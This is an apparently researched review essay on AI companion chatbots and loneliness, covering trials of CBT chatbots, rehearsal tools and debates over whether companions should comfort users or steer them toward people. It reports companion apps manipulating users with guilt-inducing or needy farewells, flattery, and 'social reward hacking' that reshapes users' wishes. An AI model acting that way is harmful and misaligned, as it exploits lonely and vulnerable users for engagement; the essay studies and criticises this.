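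The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user in 200 conversations with each of six popular apps. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's reply. PolyBuzz responded manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, never responded manipulatively, so a companion evidently doesn't need these tactics to function.

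To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit, and could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would want to stop using the app.

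| Reply to the user's goodbye | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

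Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The hint worked best, and it did not make people significantly more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would miss the most effective tactic. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the hint, while anger led some people to answer the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people kept talking after any of the tactics.

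De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. That describes the number of messages, which was close to zero after a neutral farewell. The longest average delay was about 82 seconds. Many conversations also end without a goodbye. In the researchers' data from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one. Even if 23% of users say goodbye, 59% of them meet a manipulative reply, and each stays 82 seconds longer, the average conversation grows by only:

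0.23 × 0.59 × 82 ≈ 11 seconds

People who talk for longer say goodbye more often, so the effect on devoted users could be larger. People also did not always stay willingly. In about three-quarters of the 250 conversations the researchers read that had continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying out of politeness. When the chatbot said it feared being alone, one person assured it that it had been "more than enough".

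Guilt did not explain why people stayed, but they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Guilt might work better on someone who has confided in a companion for a year. Some apps appeal to such a history. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that when users try to delete their Character.AI accounts, they see a message that refers to "the love that we shared".

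Guilt toward a chatbot could also affect users' relationships with people, which is the more serious concern for loneliness. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, one teenager who liked a schoolmate described feeling guilty, as if acting on it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real.

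## Chatbots that teach, rehearse or introduce people to others

Besides keeping lonely people company, a chatbot can try to do what helped in trials with people. It can teach users to question gloomy thoughts, let them practice a conversation they dread, or encourage them to contact someone. There is some evidence for the teaching and the encouragement. A chatbot that taught CBT reduced students' loneliness over one week, and an app that also urged students to connect with others reduced it slightly over six weeks. Some users say practicing with a chatbot prepared them for a difficult occasion, but it is unclear whether the practice makes anyone less lonely.

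### From a gloomy thought to a small test

CRBot, a chatbot built on GPT-4, guides users through cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT in which people examine a distorted thought and replace it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe its three steps in *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*. The chatbot first asks what happened and what the user thought about it. Martin might write that Ruth hasn't answered his message and that he thinks she doesn't want to see him. The chatbot then asks for evidence. He might answer that Ruth has posted a photograph since he wrote, but that she once drove him to the hospital at night. Finally, it asks him to rewrite the thought to fit the facts, perhaps as "I don't know why she hasn't answered."

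A CBT therapist would often add a test. Martin could write down how likely he thinks Ruth is to refuse, suggest a particular weekend, and compare her answer with his prediction. CRBot's three steps end before this test, so Martin may think of a kinder explanation but won't find out whether it is true unless he asks Ruth.

In 95 conversations with 19 users, CRBot wrote an average of 248 words and the user wrote 94. Four mental health professionals who had not helped design the chatbot read the conversations and thought it followed the steps properly, asked good open questions and acknowledged users' feelings. But they also found leading questions, unwanted advice, misunderstood cues and too much positivity. If a chatbot asks Martin, "Isn't it more likely that she's just busy?", it gives him reassurance but no practice in weighing evidence. The reassurance would also be wrong if Ruth had lost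 interest.

For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and had used AI models for support. Participants liked being able to set the pace, not feeling judged, and getting help to organize and reframe their thoughts. They found the models useful for everyday worries and loneliness but inadequate for trauma, crises and complicated social problems. But loneliness can result from a complicated social problem, as when a man's brother stops speaking to him after their father's funeral. A chatbot may help him with the loneliness but handle the quarrel badly because it has only his side of the story.

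### Trials of chatbots that teach CBT

The most encouraging loneliness trial tested Psy-Bot, a chatbot that taught one CBT lesson a day for a week. *Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 100 Chinese university students to the chatbot or a waitlist. The lessons took 20 to 30 minutes and covered topics such as bullying, adjusting to a new place and worrying about money. Loneliness on the full UCLA scale fell significantly in the chatbot group but not in the waitlist group. The effect was −0.60 (interval −1.00 to −0.20), about the same as the average for psychological interventions in Lasgaard's large review.

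The two figures aren't directly comparable, however. Wang and colleagues based theirs on how much each student's score changed. Changes over a week usually vary less than scores do, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger effect. The chatbot group also began 2.5 points lonelier than the waitlist group, so some of its improvement may be a return toward the average. The trial ended on day 7, so it didn't measure whether the students were still less lonely a month later.

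Unlike a current AI companion, Psy-Bot composed only 10% of its replies itself. The researchers had written about 70% in advance, and another 20% came from templates. The trial is therefore evidence that CBT exercises can help when a chat program delivers them, but it is little guide to the effects of open conversation with a modern model. The course also taught social skills, mindfulness and planning enjoyable activities, so questioning gloomy thoughts may account for only part of the benefit.

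A trial with a tougher comparison found a weaker result. In *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024) compared Fido, a Polish chatbot that teaches CBT, with a self-help book in young adults with mild anxiety or depression. According to Meier (2026), in *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, loneliness fell by 2.4 points on the UCLA scale with Fido and by 0.9 points with the book. With 81 participants, a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Because a book can explain the same exercises, the trial tested what the conversation added, which may have been little.

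Most research on therapy chatbots concerns depression and anxiety. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies in which depression consistently fell in the short term, while the results for anxiety were mixed. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, with 106 people who had depression, generalized anxiety or an eating disorder. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average. Loneliness and depression worsen each other, so these chatbots might also make people less lonely. But people whose depression lifts may still have nobody to confide in, so researchers need to measure loneliness separately.

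### What a human guide adds

The Swiss internet program in which people did better with a human guide than with automated messages suggests that a chatbot might help by responding to each person's work and questions. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness* describes the program's nine modules, which took about 50 minutes each. Coaches commented on each participant's work every week and answered questions. The automated messages were the same for everyone and only encouraged people to continue.

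A chatbot could comment on someone's exercises and answer questions, so it might provide part of what the automated messages lacked. But it would not help if participants benefited mainly from knowing that a person would read their work. Researchers could test this by offering the same program with a coach, a chatbot or standard messages. The trial might also help explain why such programs fail to help some people, which *Internet-based self-help for loneliness from the users’ perspective* notes is poorly understood.

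Users may also lose interest. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, had 26 students do daily CBT exercises for two weeks with either a chatbot or a small robot, both using GPT-3.5. The share of replies that showed active engagement fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot and rose from 84% to 90% with the robot. By the end, students also shared opinions and feelings less often with the chatbot and more often with the robot. Only 12 students used the chatbot, so these percentages are rough.

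Greater engagement doesn't necessarily reduce loneliness. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* reports that adding a social robot to an internet CBT program helped people stick to it but did not make them significantly less lonely. The participants had only three sessions, and most were already in fairly good mental health.

Combining a chatbot with a human group may be more promising. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot in which students in group counseling could also use a CBT chatbot between meetings. They became less anxious and their well-being improved, but the pilot was too small to establish that the chatbot was the cause, and the reported benefits don't include reduced loneliness. Still, participants in such a program keep the company of the group, which may have been an important part of what worked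 in the human trials.

### Seven trials of technology

Meier pooled seven randomized trials of technology for loneliness, with 580 participants. The average SMD was −0.21, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.17, so on average technology might work as well as therapy or not at all. The prediction interval for a new program was wider, from −1.14 to 0.63. Meier rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

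The table shows how much average loneliness changed in each trial, in points on the version of the UCLA scale that the researchers used.

| Program | Compared with | Items on scale | Change with program | Change in comparison group | Published SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fido, a CBT chatbot | Self-help book | 20 | −2.4 | −0.9 | 0.00 |
| Web-based CBT self-help | Waitlist | 9 | −1.4 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
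| Online self-care program | Waitlist | 20 | −8.5 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| Group CBT over Zoom | Waitlist | 3 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.82 |
| Online support group | Usual care | 20 | −2.6 | −0.9 | −0.05 |
| Video calls with family | Usual care | 10 | −2.9 | −2.3 | 0.00 |
| Robot seal | Standard activities | 20 | −4.2 | +2.2 | −1.05 |

The published effect for the online self-care program can't be right. Loneliness fell 7.4 points more among the high school students who used it than among those on the waitlist. The standard deviation was about 10.6, so the effect should be around −0.7, but the meta-analysis counts it as zero. This trial carries about 16% of the weight in the average, so correcting it would give roughly:

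−0.21 + 0.16 × (−0.7) ≈ −0.32

Some of the other published effects also look too small for the changes in the table, so the true average may be better than the published one, though still very uncertain.

Even a corrected average would give developers almost no evidence about whether companions built on current AI models work, because Meier's search ended in August 2024 and Fido was the only chatbot among the seven programs. The two trials with clear benefits tested a robot seal and therapy in which people met over Zoom.

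*Digital bridges to social connection* (Hansen, Johansen and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, gives more precise figures for other kinds of digital programs, based on 40 randomized trials published since 2022. Psychological programs that people worked through by themselves had an average effect of −0.19 (interval −0.31 to −0.07), and those with a group or social element had an average effect of −0.34 (−0.52 to −0.15). The difference could be due to chance, but Lasgaard's review also found an advantage for groups. Conversational robots, including Fido, had an average effect of −0.08, but with only two trials the interval ran from −0.64 to 0.48.

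Someone who uses a CBT chatbot alone can therefore probably expect a small benefit, closer to −0.2 than to the −0.60 from the Psy-Bot trial. A modern chatbot might do better because it can respond to what the user writes, but a good trial would have to show this.

### Rehearsing a difficult conversation

Users can practice with a chatbot before they face a real person. In role-play, Martin could type what he wants to say to Ruth, and the chatbot could answer as she might. He could try an apology for his coldness, see that it sounds like an accusation, and rewrite it. Another form of practice is imaginal exposure, in which a person with social anxiety repeatedly imagines a feared situation in detail until it becomes less frightening.

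In *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that helps users rehearse feared social situations in their imagination. Users choose one of eight situations, such as a party, a job interview or meeting a new roommate. The chatbot asks about the place, the people, the sights and sounds, and the user's thoughts and feelings. It then writes a second-person script, starting with a line such as "You step into the crowded room", and turns it into a recording the user can play repeatedly.

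Nineteen young people with symptoms of social anxiety completed 88 exercises over two weeks. One said the tool had helped with meeting a new roommate because it stopped them from imagining the worst, and another felt better prepared for an interview. Others wanted more from it, including one who complained that the chatbot "just regurgitated what I said to it" and taught them nothing about the situation. A therapist objected that it didn't explore the past experiences that made someone so anxious, or build on what the person had said before. Many chatbots now have memory, which could help with the second problem.

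This is weak evidence that rehearsal works. The study had no control group and relied on users' own accounts of whether practice had helped them with real people. The five therapists who praised the realistic scripts had also helped design the tool. The 19 users had the same average age, depression score and anxiety score as the 19 who tried CRBot, so they are probably the same people. The two studies therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence. The researchers excluded anyone with severe symptoms, who may have the most to gain from practicing in private.

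The skill may not carry over fully. When a chatbot playing Ruth refuses an invitation, Martin knows he has lost nothing, whereas the strangers in Sandstrom's trial could really have turned the students away. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user may also play an unrealistically forgiving friend. And a person can use preparation to put off the real conversation, for example by practicing an invitation every evening for a week without sending it.

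A proper test would ask lonely or socially anxious people to name a conversation they have been avoiding. Researchers would randomly assign them to practice it with a chatbot, write about it or do nothing, then check whether they had the conversation and how the other person felt it went. The other person's opinion matters because a user may feel more confident without becoming any easier to talk to.

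Some designers want practice to be the whole purpose of a companion. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) proposes role-play that the app clearly marks as fiction, and a companion with a fixed lifespan that is meant to leave its user with skills for human relationships. The companion is shown as a cloud so that it seems less like a person. These designs are illustrations, so we don't yet know whether people would choose such a companion or learn the skills from it.

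### Encouraging users to contact people

The closest thing to a randomized test of a companion that steers users toward other people is a trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the app to half of 486 students at three American colleges for six weeks in the fall of 2024 and put the rest on a waitlist.

The app's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels and talks it over. It then suggests an activity, such as paying someone a compliment, having a deeper conversation with a friend, listing three good things or going for a mindful walk. The user earns badges for completing activities and gets a weekly summary. When users describe a conflict, Sunnie is instructed to guide them toward talking constructively with the other person.

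On the three-item UCLA scale, average loneliness fell from 5.58 to 5.10 with the app and from 5.60 to 5.40 without it. The app group's extra improvement was 0.28 points. Dividing by the starting standard deviation gives:

−0.28 / 1.65 ≈ −0.17

This is roughly equivalent to the app leading 28 in every 100 students to answer one of the three questions one step less lonely. Students with the app also felt more a part of their campus community, by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

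The app's social suggestions may have had little to do with the improvement. The improvement is about the same size as the average for digital psychological programs that people use alone (−0.19), so there is no sign that the suggestions made this app work better than others. The app also included a friendly chatbot and mindfulness and gratitude exercises, any of which might account for the result. Cachia and colleagues suspect that taking action to connect with others contributed, but they did not report how often students contacted other people. When asked what the app was like, only 10% of users mentioned social benefits, compared with 58% who mentioned general well-being.

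The waitlist comparison is another weakness. The participants were students, many from psychology courses, and the researchers had not selected them for loneliness. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish. Another, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. He also led the audit that found no manipulative farewells in the app.

In a larger trial now under way, the *Study of Student Flourishing*, Flourish Science plans to enroll 2,500 students and assign them to the app alone, the app with a friend or relative they invite, or a list of mental health resources. The trial should show whether using the app with someone else works better than using it alone. It will not isolate the effect of the chatbot's advice, because both app groups receive the same suggestions.

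No randomized trial seems to have compared the same companion with and without encouragement to contact other people. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. Both versions could be equally warm and have the same memory, but only one would ask about the user's friends, suggest small steps and follow up. Researchers would measure loneliness and contact with people for several months, including after participants lost access to the companion. They would also need to record how many people stopped using each version, because a companion can't influence people who no longer use it.

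### Helping people talk to each other

A chatbot can also join a conversation between two people. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) describes one that guides couples in sharing personal things with each other. Couples felt more capable and safer when the chatbot actively guided them than when they received only questions. These people already had partners, and feeling safe during an exercise doesn't mean they were less lonely afterward. But the design avoids a weakness of private companions, because each person confides in someone who can respond, remember it and confide in return.

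An introduction may be the more useful step for someone who lacks friends. The best evidence comes from Li's trial, in which students who texted a randomly chosen classmate became less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot did not. Matching the students required no AI, and they texted on Discord, a free chat app. UBC News describes pairing people as the simpler, low-tech option. A companion could still help by noticing that a user is new in town, offering an introduction and suggesting a first message. It might also suggest a second message if the first gets a short reply, since someone who expects rejection could take that as a refusal. It is worth testing whether this would bring in people who would otherwise never sign up to meet someone.

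Introducing people through an app also carries risks that Li's campus trial largely avoided because its participants were all first-year students at one university. A commercial companion that matched lonely strangers would have to protect them from fraud and harassment, and get their permission before using anything they had confided.

Hansen and colleagues recommend using digital tools to direct people to non-digital programs. A chatbot could do this by suggesting a nearby choir or walking group. This would be technically easy to add, since Flourish already looks up local services when it detects that a user may be in danger. Persuading a lonely person to go is harder. The Hong Kong callers who used behavioral activation dealt with this by planning the visit in detail. A chatbot could likewise ask a widow which evening suits her, how she will get there and what she fears will happen when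 she walks in, then ask the day after the visit how it went.

A companion could suggest volunteering to support others, rather than a group for lonely people, to a user who would be embarrassed to ask for company but glad to be useful. One of the randomized trials that Hansen and colleagues reviewed enrolled 375 lonely people in Hong Kong, aged 50 to 70, and trained some of them to make supportive phone calls to others. The trial found a significant effect on social isolation.

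## Should a companion satisfy its users or steer them toward people?

Some writers think a companion should give users the comfort they come for. Others think it should lead them back to people, because lasting improvement seems to depend on human relationships. A third group wants the companion to ask users what they want from their social lives and help them get it. This third position fits the evidence best, because the same remark about friends can help one user and hurt another. But it is harder to defend when the companion has changed what the user wants.

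### Comfort for its own sake

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, examines how a program's words make people feel, leaving aside whether the program can feel empathy. It argues that human welfare could improve if more people felt heard and cared for. Unlike people, a chatbot also doesn't tire of listening.

The psychologist Paul Bloom makes the strongest case for letting AI comfort people who can do nothing about their loneliness. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, Bloom (2025) writes that loneliness should prompt people to act, but that for some old or cognitively impaired people it only causes needless suffering, and comforting them is "simply humane". In Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he gives the example of an 80-year-old with dementia who has no visitors and keeps repeating himself. A chatbot would talk to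 him for hours.

It is hard to deny that even brief relief is good. Some of Bloom's evidence is weak, though. In one study he cites, health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as empathic about ten times as often as doctors'. But the raters were not the patients, and Inzlicht and colleagues themselves say that how the recipient feels matters most.

Bloom does not want everyone's loneliness relieved this way, because he worries that people who could act on the feeling, especially the young, will stop trying to make themselves understood. The evidence is mixed. People who used Replika in Guingrich and Graziano's trial wanted company more after a week or two, but in other trials AI use reduced contact with people. Even without AI, lasting loneliness does not always lead people to seek others out.

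The other argument for satisfying users is that adults have a right to choose their own company, even if they choose a chatbot over a party. But some of the chatbot users in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* would prefer a close friend or a mental health professional and feel they can't get either. A companion could respect their decision to use a chatbot and still help them look for a friend or professional.

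Some philosophers object to companions even when users feel better. Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, argues that a language model can't care about a person for their own sake or be cared about in that way, and that some relationships that mimic friendship are therefore bad in themselves. If this is right, a companion could harm a lonely man in a way that no loneliness questionnaire would detect. But he might reasonably accept that harm if he would otherwise spend the evening alone.

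### The case for steering

Poonsiriwong and colleagues want companions to be "bridges, not destinations". In one of their designs, the app suggests getting back in touch with an old friend and lets the user write the message on the spot. In another, the app invites a user who has contacted a friend despite social anxiety to consider ending the relationship with the companion. Less drastically, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that a well-designed companion could help users approach human relationships with more maturity and skill.

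The case for steering users toward people rests partly on the claim that lasting improvement comes through other people. In Li's trial, students who texted a peer became less lonely and those who texted a chatbot did not. But the Swedish online CBT program also reduced loneliness without introducing anyone to new friends, so for some people, changing how they think about others may be enough. A companion that only chats pleasantly doesn't connect users with other people or change how they think about them.

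The case also rests on the claim that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they benefit. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analyzed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. They sorted the respondents into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who felt intimately bonded with it. They then compared two outcomes: how close and cared for the AI made people feel, and how lonely they had been over the past two weeks.

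Group membership explained 34% of the variation in closeness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. On scales from 1 to 7, the most bonded group averaged 6.0 for closeness and 2.6 for loneliness, while the most detached group averaged 2.7 for closeness and 4.1 for loneliness.

The most bonded users were therefore the least lonely, which doesn't fit the view that such bonds make people lonely. But this group contained only about 30 people, and the survey can't show what caused the difference. The contrast between 34% and 4% also comes partly from the wording of the questions, since one was about the effect of using AI and the other was about life in general. Even so, a company that measured only how cared for its users felt would learn little about how lonely they were.

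The French trial is better evidence because its participants enjoyed their conversations but were lonelier at the end of the month. The Association for Psychological Science compares chatbots to potato chips, which taste good but don't make a meal.

Enjoying a companion can also change what people want from others. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults with AI partners said constant validation made them more confident and less anxious. But one woman said talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. The study suggests that a relationship centered on one person's needs may make the give and take of human relationships feel like a burden.

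Satisfaction still has value. Pleasure is part of a good life, and users will delete a companion that bores or nags them, so it won't be able to steer them toward other people.

### Asking users what they want

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI should cater to what users want now or challenge them for the sake of their long-term good. They would allow it to help people change by giving relevant information and sound arguments, "if this is sought by the user". For example, a companion would ask a man about his sister if he had said he wanted to stop avoiding her, but if he wanted to talk about football, it would talk about football.

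This position avoids the main faults of the others, which are assuming that everyone who opens a chat app wants a better social life and treating the wish to chat tonight as the only wish that counts.

A companion can change the wishes it is supposed to serve. Kirk and colleagues warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape what users want and believe, getting longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of their well-being. Suppose the woman with the boyfriend now says she doesn't mind drifting away from him. She may have realized the relationship was poor, or the companion may have made ordinary compromise seem intolerable.

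Kirk and colleagues propose helping users notice patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse if they were aware of them. But someone who has grown used to having no friends might endorse having none, and the researchers admit that it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. It would help to ask users about their social lives at the start, before they become attached, and compare their later answers with the first ones. A change would be a reason to discuss it with the user, though it would not prove that the companion had done harm.

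### A break-even model

A simple model shows why the right behavior depends on the user. Let r be the relief a chat gives, h the value of a human contact, and d the fraction of such a contact that the chat replaces. Then:

net benefit = r − d × h

The chat helps only when r is greater than d × h. As an invented example, suppose a chat is worth 2 points and an evening with other people is worth 10.

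A widower with no visitors has no contact to lose, so d is 0:

2 − 0 × 10 = 2

A student who stays in her room to chat and skips dinner with her housemates loses the whole evening, so d is 1:

2 − 1 × 10 = −8

If she would have missed half of those dinners anyway, d is 0.5 and the result is −3. She breaks even when d is 2/10, or 0.2, so the chats do more harm than good if they make her miss more than one dinner in five.

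Steering is an attempt to lower d, even below zero. Suppose the companion starts asking who is cooking tonight. The student finds this slightly annoying, so each chat is worth only 1.5 points, but for every ten chats she goes to one extra dinner:

1.5 − (−0.1) × 10 = 2.5

She is now better off than if she had chatted and still gone to every dinner. The same question annoys the widower just as much, but he has no dinner to go to, so his benefit falls from 2 to 1.5.

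The model's results depend on numbers that nobody has measured for individual users. Trials suggest that d is above zero on average, at least for some kinds of AI use. The relief and the contact also need to be valued over the same period. A chat may help for an hour, but a dinner can lead to a friendship that lasts for years, so the student's loss could be much larger than 8.

Other people's decisions can also change d. Suppose the local council cancels the widower's only weekly visit because he now talks to an AI companion every day. Each chat then replaces a seventh of a visit, and he still gains slightly, at 2 − 10/7 ≈ 0.6 points per chat. But a visitor might notice if he stopped eating. If that makes the visit worth 20 points instead of 10, he is worse off, at 2 − 20/7 ≈ −0.9 points per chat.

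### People who signed up for help

Much of the evidence for therapy and behavioral activation comes from people who agreed to join a program, but many companion users want something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 404 regular users in which fun and curiosity were the main reasons for using a companion.

A program that helps people who signed up for it may not work for people who came for a chat. Even in the Hong Kong trial, where everyone had agreed to receive calls, participants were more likely to keep up the friendly chats than the calls that taught skills. People who had never asked for help would probably give up on skills training sooner.

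Evidence that something works also doesn't give a developer permission to do it to people. Exercise classes may help patients who join them, but that doesn't entitle a barber to make his customers exercise, though he may still ask how someone's knee is.

A companion needs about as little permission to ask after a user's friend, or to decline to agree that she is heartless, as the barber needs to ask his question. It also can't avoid influencing users by keeping quiet, because Cheng and colleagues noticed that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The trials enrolled volunteers, so they justify offering users a program, but not starting one without telling them.

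### When a suggestion sounds like rejection

If a user writes that nobody cares about him and his companion asks whether he has thought of calling a friend, he may conclude that the chatbot is rejecting him too. Lonely people tend to expect rejection, and some are very attached to their companions. De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member.

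No experiment described here tested how lonely users react to such suggestions. The nearest parallel is reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. The researchers Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think such reminders could make lonely users more distressed, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Their warning is plausible, but it comes from an opinion paper and no trial is cited to support it.

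The risk probably depends on whether the companion seems to be ending the conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines replies to people with suicidal thoughts who have refused to contact anyone else. It scores pressing for outside help separately from offering to keep talking, because a chatbot can do both in one reply, for example by urging the user to talk to someone else and adding that "it's okay to talk to me for now".

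Martin might accept a suggestion in that form. The design by Poonsiriwong and colleagues that invites users to end the relationship with their companion after they contact a friend seems riskier, even though users can decline. Someone who has just found the courage to write to a friend, and doesn't yet know whether she will answer, could feel that they are losing their companion because they succeeded.

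When someone's life is in danger, the case for pressing them to contact someone is much stronger, even if that risks seeming like rejection. But a suggestion may not be enough. Nautilus describes a young woman who killed herself although ChatGPT had urged her to reach out to someone immediately. Her mother, Laura Reiley, fears that AI companions make it easier for people to avoid talking to others about the hardest things.

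### Agreeing in advance

Steering is paternalistic when it overrides users' choices for their own good. Suppose Martin says in January that he wants to repair his friendship with Ruth and asks the companion to keep him to it. If the companion asks about her in March, it isn't being paternalistic, even if the question annoys him, because it is following his own plan.

Some people already use AI to help them leave an AI companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a user who left a companion after agreeing on "hard rules" with a different AI assistant, including not sending "one last message". The user kept the rules "even when every part of me wanted to break them".

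The researchers studied posts about such endings in five online communities. Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to move on more easily than those whose companion had changed or disappeared. People who choose to leave may already be ready to move on, so the posts can't show that having the choice made moving on easier. But the posts suggest that some users want limits and can set their own.

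A user's agreement at the start doesn't settle everything. Ticking a box among the terms of service isn't the same as making a plan, and even a sincere plan can go out of date. If Martin's mother died in February and he wanted to talk about nothing else, a companion that kept asking about Ruth would be following his earlier instructions while ignoring what he now wanted.

If he refuses on a bad night, the companion shouldn't abandon the plan for good either, or he would gain nothing by making it. It should drop the subject that evening and ask later whether he still wants help. Steering him this way is barely paternalistic, because he chose the aim and can change it.

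### The seller's interest

The appeal to user choice is less convincing if the company profits from one of the choices. In *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026) describe AI friends as scaffolds, or outside supports for how people think and act. They call a scaffold hostile when it undermines its users' interests and furthers those of someone who helped build it. In their view, companies profit from AI friends while users become dependent, lose social skills and have less motivation to see people.

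Profit alone doesn't show that users are choosing badly. A pub landlord earns money from his regulars, and most of them are there because they like it. But a seller can't defend a product by saying that users chose it if the seller interfered with that choice, as a landlord would by making customers feel guilty about leaving.

Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described companions that told them they were needed and made love conditional on how much the user put into the relationship. De Freitas argues that such messages appeal to both people's wish for comfort and their urge to look after others. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need.

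Bloom points out that users can ask their companions for less flattery and more disagreement. Some will, but most people in Ibrahim's blind comparison preferred the flattering chatbot. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive, who described a companion that is always there and never criticizes, and asked, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

The same interest is also a reason to distrust steering. A company that earns more the longer people chat has little reason to send them to a choir they might enjoy, and it could add a few weak suggestions just for appearances. A company that sells introductions might pester people who are content alone. Whether a companion aims to satisfy or to steer, someone other than the seller needs to check what happens to users. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* (2025) reports that experts want regulators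 to put long-term well-being ahead of "superficial and myopic engagement metrics".

### Teenagers

The case for steering is strongest for teenagers. They are still learning to make friends, most see people their own age every day, and the argument that adults may choose their own company doesn't fully apply to them. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen an AI companion over a real person for a serious conversation.

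Bloom worries about a teenager who never learns to notice when he is boring people because his companion is always fascinated. In the break-even model, such a teenager loses practice with people as well as their company, so h is high. However, 18% of teenagers in the same survey had used a companion to work on their social skills.

A companion that steers teenagers toward people should not assume that those people should be their parents. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found posts by users who felt safe exploring their gender identity, sexuality or mental health only with a companion. One user realized that they were transgender, credited the companion with giving them the confidence to come out, and then chose to leave it. Not all of the users' ages are known, but a teenager with a hostile family could be in the same position. A companion might ask them whether they would trust a teacher, a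 friend or an aunt.

### Housebound older people

The case for comforting users is strongest for those who are most isolated. Harvard D3 reports that about a third of older people feel isolated, and that a week of short chats eased loneliness most among those who were most isolated at the start. Repeatedly suggesting that someone meet people could be cruel if they have nobody to call.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow disagrees, arguing in Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* that each interaction an older person has with a robot is one less opportunity to interact with a human. In the break-even model, this amounts to setting d at 1, which is far too high for the widower with no visitors. Sparrow's warning that companions let governments avoid their responsibilities is harder to answer, because a cheap app could become an excuse to cut visits. He also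 concedes, in 1News' *AI chatbots are no substitute for human friends* (2026), that companions may reduce loneliness for some people, though not social isolation.

Sparrow also finds it disrespectful to design such companions for older people when nobody would think them desirable for the young. Some difference in treatment is justified because a 16-year-old usually has more chances to meet people than a housebound woman of 85. But it would be disrespectful to assume that she has none. She may have a sister she could phone or a former colleague who would like to visit, so a companion should ask before deciding that comfort is all she needs.

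Older people also need protection from companions that act needy. De Freitas suggests those who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable because they have fewer people or animals to look after.

### People leaving abusive relationships

None of the trials described here tested companions with people leaving abusive partners, so advice for them has to rest on argument. A companion that treated all human contact as good would get this case badly wrong, because time with an abusive partner has a negative value in the model. If that value, h, is −5 for an evening with the partner, and a chat worth 2 points replaces that evening, the net benefit is 2 − 1 × (−5) = 7.

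The usual ways of steering users toward people could also be dangerous. It makes sense to ask Martin what else Ruth's silence might mean, but a woman whose partner has hit her doesn't need help thinking of kinder explanations. She may be right to be afraid of him. The experiments in which flattery made people less willing to apologize used everyday conflicts, so they don't justify encouraging her to make amends.

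Comfort alone isn't enough for a user whose partner abuses her. Abusers often cut their partners off from friends and family, so contact with a sister or a domestic violence service may matter more to her than to almost any other user. She needs to choose whom to contact and when, because her partner may read her messages or become more violent if he learns she plans to leave.

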